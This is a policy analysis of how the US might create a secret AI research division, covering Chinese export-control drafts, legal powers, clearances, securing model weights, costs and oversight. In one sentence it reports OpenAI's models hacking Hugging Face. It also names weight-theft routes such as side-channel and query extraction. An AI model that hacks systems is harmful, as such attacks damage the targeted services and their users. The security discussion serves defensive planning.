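On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, a Chinese company could let foreigners use its models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but would face controls on deploying a restricted model abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The US directive of June 2026, by contrast, treated a foreign customer's use of Fable 5 as an export.

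Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China's draft rules would bar companies from exporting the core technology of models trained on especially sensitive national data, or of AI agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. These limits depend on a model's training data or intended use, which officials can check more easily than what a general model might be able to do.

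Other technologies would need permission. Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, lists three tests for large models, any one of which is enough:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first test may apply to few Chinese models for now. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, about a seventeenth of the threshold. The ranking test would adjust as the leading models improve, but officials would have to decide whose ranking to use.

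The draft also bans exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and restricts AI tools for finding software flaws. Officials would face the same difficulty as American developers, because a good general model can both generate malicious code and find software flaws.

The draft's most important exception covers technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Rong gives the example of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which ranks in the world's top ten but would be exempt from the controls because anyone can download its weights. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which has more than 2 trillion parameters, would not qualify because it is closed.

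This makes some sense as a way to stop foreign companies from acquiring technology that so far only China has, but little as a way to stop criminals from getting dangerous models. Rong thinks the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore, helped push officials towards the new rules. Meta agreed to buy Manus for at least $2 billion, the Chinese government blocked the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that it would stay independent. The exception also reflects the fact that officials cannot recall published weights.

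Officials may still have some say before a model becomes public. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax completed a registration process for releasing models openly and licensing them overseas. The consultation on the draft rules closed on 15 November, and companies must register certain transfers until the final rules take effect.

The American lead over open-weight models therefore depends partly on decisions in Beijing. Reuters reported in July, according to AsiaOne, that Chinese authorities had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, criminals elsewhere would have to wait longer for a model without filters, and an American review could run longer before it became pointless. The Chinese government would still have the models, and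 American officials would find it much harder to tell how far those models were behind American ones.

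## The law, staff, buildings and money a division would need

Good filters and slow rivals would make a division worth having, but to set one up, officials would need legal power over private developers, staff they could trust with secrets, secure buildings, and money to cover the cost of delayed sales. They would also need a procedure for ending the secrecy.

### What officials can demand without a new law

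| Tool | What it can require of a private developer | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Fill government orders first, and perhaps accept new contracts | It obtains products for the government but does not keep them from other customers |
| Export controls | Get a licence before giving foreigners a technology | Americans can still use it |
| Patent secrecy order | Keep quiet about an invention in a patent application | A developer can avoid it by not applying |
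| Contract terms | Whatever the company agrees to, such as a classified version or a review of its publications | The company has to want the contract |

The Defense Production Act looks like the most powerful law available. Congress passed it during the Korean War so that the President could direct industry for national defence. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes two powers. The first lets the government require a company to fill its order before anyone else's. Agencies use it regularly, even for software. The second lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, and make a company accept a contract. Officials used it to ration copper and aluminium in the 1950s but have rarely used it since, so its limits are largely untested.

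The Pentagon could use a priority order to get the ordinary commercial version of a company's best model for classified work. If it demanded the model without the company's usage limits, it would argue that this was the same product on different terms, and the company would argue that it sells no such product. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government. An order to retrain the model would be harder to defend, because regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. Such an order might also force a company to express values it rejects, which raises an unsettled First Amendment question.

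None of these orders would keep a model from the public. Mark and Scher point out that the Act exists to secure supplies, not to restrict access to them. On a generous reading, it might let officials make cloud companies serve government-approved customers first or turn others away. Advanced chips might also count as scarce materials, but weights are hard to call scarce because anyone who has them can copy them. The Act could therefore help the government obtain computers for a secret project but probably could not stop a developer from selling a model.

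The Act also lapses unless Congress renews it, and the extension in force in early 2026 ran only to September. In October the Trump administration still planned to spend up to $150 million of the Act's funds on oil refineries, according to the US Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), but that does not show whether the power to compel companies is still in force. When Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that this would shatter the Act's bipartisan support (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026)). Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by the end of that week.

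A threat can work even when its legal basis is doubtful. Refusing an order under the Act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for emergency relief. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against companies that do not cooperate. Companies have reason to believe him because the June directive on foreign nationals took Fable 5 offline.

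Contracts are more legally secure because both sides consent. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) treats the Anthropic dispute as an issue for lawyers to raise with technology companies that are new to defence work. A company with large commercial sales can turn a contract down, though Anthropic's defeat in the Washington appeals court suggests that refusing the Pentagon's terms can harm the company.

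### Would born-secret AI research need a new law?

A division would almost certainly need a new law, because the existing born-secret rule covers only nuclear information and ordinary classification does not clearly cover a company's own work. If a model's answer contained a new nuclear bomb design, it would probably count as Restricted Data, but a method for training the model would not.

Stretching an existing law to cover AI research would be risky. Under the "major questions doctrine", courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court used the doctrine in 2022 against a plan to move electricity generation away from coal and, according to Rozenshtein, has since used it against President Trump's emergency tariffs. In 2024 the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear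 laws. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency can currently classify AI research or block the release of open weights.

The government could achieve part of the same result through voluntary agreements. The Atomic Energy Commission controlled KMS's fusion research through a contract that paid the company nothing. A similar agreement might work for a few large AI companies, but it would not cover a university researcher who wants to publish.

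After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Shutting down a system would not make the research behind it secret.

### What the First Amendment would allow

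Even a clear law would face constitutional limits. Courts presume that a government order forbidding publication in advance, called a "prior restraint," is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, *The New York Times* had obtained a classified Defense Department study. The classification did not itself stop the newspaper from publishing, so the government had to ask the courts for an order, which the Supreme Court refused.

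A law that classified AI research would work best against people who had accepted clearances and promised to keep secrets. To enforce it against anyone else, the government would have to show direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Mark and Scher doubted in 2025 that the government could show this, because AI, unlike the hydrogen bomb, had not demonstrated destructive power.

The encryption weaknesses that AI models found in 2026 would make a stronger case. If a researcher published a practical attack on a common cipher, thieves could use it immediately, while banks would need months or years to replace the cipher. A paper on cheaper training would do no harm until somebody used it to build a dangerous model, so a judge would have much less reason to call the threat immediate.

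A licensing system for models has a better chance in court. Mark and Scher list four safeguards it would need if courts treated it as a restriction on speech:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a licence
- a prompt decision
- review by a court
- a duty on the government to justify a refusal

The unpublished framework under Executive Order 14409 would have trouble meeting the first of these because, as Conner notes, outsiders do not know which models it covers. The government could answer that the process is voluntary, but it would lose that defence if Congress made the process compulsory.

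Courts would also ask whether the rules targeted the content of a model's output. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making biological weapons clearly concerns content, so the government might have to show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly drawn. This is difficult but possible. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.

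Mark and Scher expect courts to accept carefully written rules, though they take seriously the possible objection that safety training also changes a model's answers on harmless or political subjects. They think free speech law protects training algorithms better than weights, which would probably make it easier for officials to restrict a product than the research behind it, as with cryptography.

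An agency with new powers could still be too slow. A major federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days open for public comment, and up to 90 more days in a final review. Those steps can take seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. That is longer than most estimates of how far open-weight models lag in hacking. A new form that collects information from ten or more companies needs separate approval, and the steps Mark and Scher list for that approval add up to 268 days.

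Congress could waive these requirements, which already have exceptions for military matters and emergencies. Faster rulemaking would let the agency keep up with new models, but it would also give smaller companies and outside experts less chance to point out mistakes, a common complaint about the unpublished framework.

### Staff who may not see the best model

A standard government background check can take months or years, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). A researcher who waited a year for a clearance could miss the whole time a model was ahead of its rivals. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that the Top Secret process is slow and misses useful information. For example, investigators may not discover a criminal record in one county if the person has moved across the country.

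Many researchers could not get an ordinary clearance because they are not US citizens. A senior researcher at a leading American AI company told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at such companies were born abroad, and that a fairly large share of employees were Chinese nationals. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers come from China, based on where they earned their first degrees. Neither figure gives the share of foreign nationals, because the first includes immigrants who have become citizens and is only one person's estimate, and the second is not a count of people working at American companies. Still, a citizens-only rule would probably exclude a large part of a company's research staff.

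The simplest argument for such a rule is that spies can pressure people with relatives in China. Harris and Harris report that Chinese officials seek information from researchers abroad by threatening their relatives' careers, medical care or freedom. But they say this also happens to some US citizens, so citizenship does not reliably show who is vulnerable. Excluding people because of their ancestry would be unfair and would drive away researchers American companies need.

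Harris and Harris would instead expand the Limited Access Authorization, which helps national laboratories employ foreign specialists. They also want better private background checks that the government would recognise. These checks would let a project keep more of its best people, but it would then have to watch them closely. Staff might have to report their foreign travel and hand over personal phones for inspection. After Edward Snowden's leaks, the NSA tightened its own controls and, among other measures, required two authorised people to approve sensitive actions.

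The effect on a company would depend on what it had to keep secret. If only the weights were secret, the strictest rules would apply to small groups, and most employees could work much as before. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of how to protect weights, told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies does not require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model.

If the model itself were classified, uncleared staff could not use it or learn what it could do. They would have to build the commercial product with an older model than the cleared team's, which would be a serious handicap at companies that write much of their code with AI. Employees told Harris and Harris that AI was already writing as much as half of their company's code in February 2025.

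The two teams would also have trouble talking to each other. Researchers told Harris and Harris that a single idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that an expert can explain such an idea in ten minutes, so a cleared researcher would have to be careful what they said even over lunch. Managers without clearances could not check the secret work, and safety staff without them could not test the most dangerous model.

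Some researchers would leave. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up if the government asked them to live in rural North Dakota. A secret team inside an existing office would be easier to recruit for than a remote site like Los Alamos, but harder to isolate.

### Why secure buildings need an early start

RAND's study defines five levels of security for model weights. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop most ordinary operations by the best state hackers, and level 5 their top-priority ones. A state that wanted to steal a uniquely powerful model would probably make the theft a top priority.

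An AI security expert told Harris and Harris in early 2025 that reaching level 4 would take at least 18 months to two years and a very large investment. The expert thought level 5 would almost certainly require new data centres. Construction alone can take well over a year.

Some protections are hard to add later because they affect the layout of the whole building. Spies can work out what a computer is doing from its electromagnetic signals, sound, vibrations and power use. Harris and Harris watched a demonstration in which hackers reconstructed the design of a small AI model from its hardware's power use alone. To prevent such attacks, builders put metal shielding around equipment, keep air ducts away from it, use fibre-optic cables instead of copper, and control the surrounding land.

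The server parts inside the building can also be a security risk. Harris and Harris report that one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the small controller chips that monitor servers. These chips keep running when the server is off and have deep access to its software, so a spy who controlled one could do a lot of damage. American replacements would take years to develop.

A secure site also has to survive sabotage. One data centre building cost about $2 billion. A former special forces operator who visited it said someone could destroy a key component for less than $20,000, and the site's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months.

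It is hard to check how serious these problems are, because most of Harris and Harris's sources are anonymous and much of the detail is blacked out. Harris and Harris also want the government to spend more on security. But the basic case for planning early does not depend on their most alarming stories, because the walls and air ducts of a working data centre are hard to move.

One group of computers probably cannot serve both the public and the most secret work. Level 5 calls for a completely isolated network, while commercial customers need to connect from outside. Nevo says there is no reliable way to put an AI system on the internet without risking that someone extracts its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it questions.

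A single campus could hold two separate data centres that shared guards and a power supply. This would be cheaper than two distant sites, but an attack on the shared power supply could stop both. The classified side would also lose income because it could not rent spare computing power to ordinary customers.

Separate buildings would not help prevent theft if both held the same weights. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share weights and differ only in their filters, so a thief would target whichever copy had weaker protection. A separate high-security building makes sense for a model the company does not sell, or for training a new model before anyone decides whether to sell it. Otherwise the commercial data centre needs the same protection as the classified one.

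### How much would secrecy cost?

Harris and Harris put the largest cloud companies' expected infrastructure spending for 2025 at $300 billion, most of it for AI. That is equal to almost 20% of the federal government's discretionary budget, which Congress sets each year and which includes defence. Government AI programmes are tiny by comparison.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure of the largest cloud companies, 2025 | $300 billion a year |
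| A programme on the scale of Apollo | About $100 billion a year |
| Genesis Mission | About $5 billion |
| Pentagon AI contracts of July 2025 | Up to $200 million per company |

The government would not have to replace all the private spending, because companies could keep selling older models. As a rough example of what a delay might cost, suppose investors put $30 billion into a new model and its data centre, and expect a return of 10% a year. Each month of delay would cost them $250 million in returns. If the equipment loses its value evenly over five years, it would also lose $500 million a month. A one-month delay would therefore cost $750 million, far more than the maximum value of a Pentagon contract, and a six-month delay would cost $4.5 billion, nearly as much as the whole Genesis Mission.

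The real cost could be lower if the company used the same computers to serve older models in the meantime, or much higher if customers moved to a competitor and stayed there. If officials never allowed the sale, investors could lose most of the $30 billion and would be reluctant to finance the next model without a guarantee.

Public compensation would make companies more willing to accept delays, and it seems fair if the whole country benefits from the secrecy. But it would also give developers a reason to exaggerate the danger of a disappointing model. Paying only for security and government testing, as Harris and Harris broadly propose, would avoid this problem but leave investors to bear the cost of lost sales.

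A cheaper approach is to make companies meet basic security standards before they get approval for new AI infrastructure, as CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from a Washington think tank, recommends. Companies could recover the cost of ordinary protection through their prices, because business and government customers tend to care about security. They could not recover the cost of a level 5 site whose model nobody could buy. CNAS also warns that the government could lose influence over a company that became too big to fail, which is a good reason not to give one company all the secret work.

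### Who would decide what companies can sell?

The NSA is an obvious candidate to approve sales because it knows the most about hacking, but it would probably approve too few and might put its own spying first. A company's board knows the model better but would probably approve too many. Congress has the most democratic authority but is too slow to judge individual models.

A civilian department is probably the best choice, with the NSA and outside experts advising on the danger. It could weigh a bank's need for a security tool against the risk of misuse. It might lack technical staff. It would also have little independence if it had to accept the Defense Department's view as final, as the Commerce Department must for some satellite conditions. Congress could instead require the civilian department to consider the military's advice and explain any disagreement in writing.

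The timetable would have to fit inside the lead over foreign open-weight models, which is about four to seven months for hacking. Existing rules suggest one possible schedule:

| Step | Possible limit | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests the model | 30 days | Early access under Executive Order 14409 |
| Civilian department decides | 30 more days | 60-day limit for satellite licences |
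| Any restriction ends unless a cabinet secretary renews it | 90 days after the decision | One-year satellite conditions |

The public would then wait no more than 150 days unless a secretary personally asked for longer. The secretary should have to show that foreign companies still lacked the ability and that defenders were using the extra time. If a foreign company released an equivalent sooner, the restriction would end unless officials could show that American sales would add to the danger.

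Short deadlines would make it easier for companies to plan and would stop officials from delaying a model by doing nothing, but they could also force a decision before anyone understood the model. Reviewing the model in stages would reduce that risk. Mark and Scher describe a system that would require a first safety case before development begins. Officials would then know much more by the time the model was ready, though earlier reviews would give them influence over research that might never lead to a product.

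### Appeals and outside checks

If the department blocks a developer's model, the developer should be able to go to court quickly. A judge could read the secret evidence in private, and the company could use a lawyer with a security clearance. This is fairer than no appeal, but the lawyer might be unable to discuss the evidence with the engineers who could rebut it. Mark and Scher also advise Congress to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, because this affects how much of a hearing the company can demand.

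Decisions to classify information need a separate appeal process, because officials could release a model and still classify what they had learned from testing it. Under the Obama administration's classification order, people with authorised access can challenge a classification and appeal to a panel of senior officials, but this does not help outsiders who cannot see the information. The ordinary ten-year classification term is much too long for most facts about a model. A new law could set a term of months and, like the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" that science and industry need.

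Congress could require regular secret reports to its committees on which models officials had restricted, for how long, and why. It could also require a public count of those models. Committees can cut a programme's money, but they would depend on officials and companies to tell them about problems. Harris and Harris often heard that some AI companies carefully filter what they tell the government. The pair want officials to be able to talk directly to technical researchers, including whistleblowers. Congress would need the same access, and employees who spoke to its committees would need protection.

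CNAS recommends that companies disclose certain severe risks to the government, especially from models they use only internally. This would cover models that never reach a release review. The disclosures would be less useful if the agency that received them also ran the secret project, since it could be reporting its own failures to itself.

Outside safety researchers could examine a secret model in confidence, much as cryptographers examined Anthropic's lattice attack, and publish a summary. A small panel would be less likely to leak than a large one, but its members might come to depend on the government for access and so avoid criticising it. Rotating the members and letting them publish their disagreements would reduce that risk.

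Some of the best reviewers would also be foreign, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5 before its launch. If the government did not want foreigners to see a secret model, it would have to find equally good reviewers at home or accept a higher risk of missing a problem.
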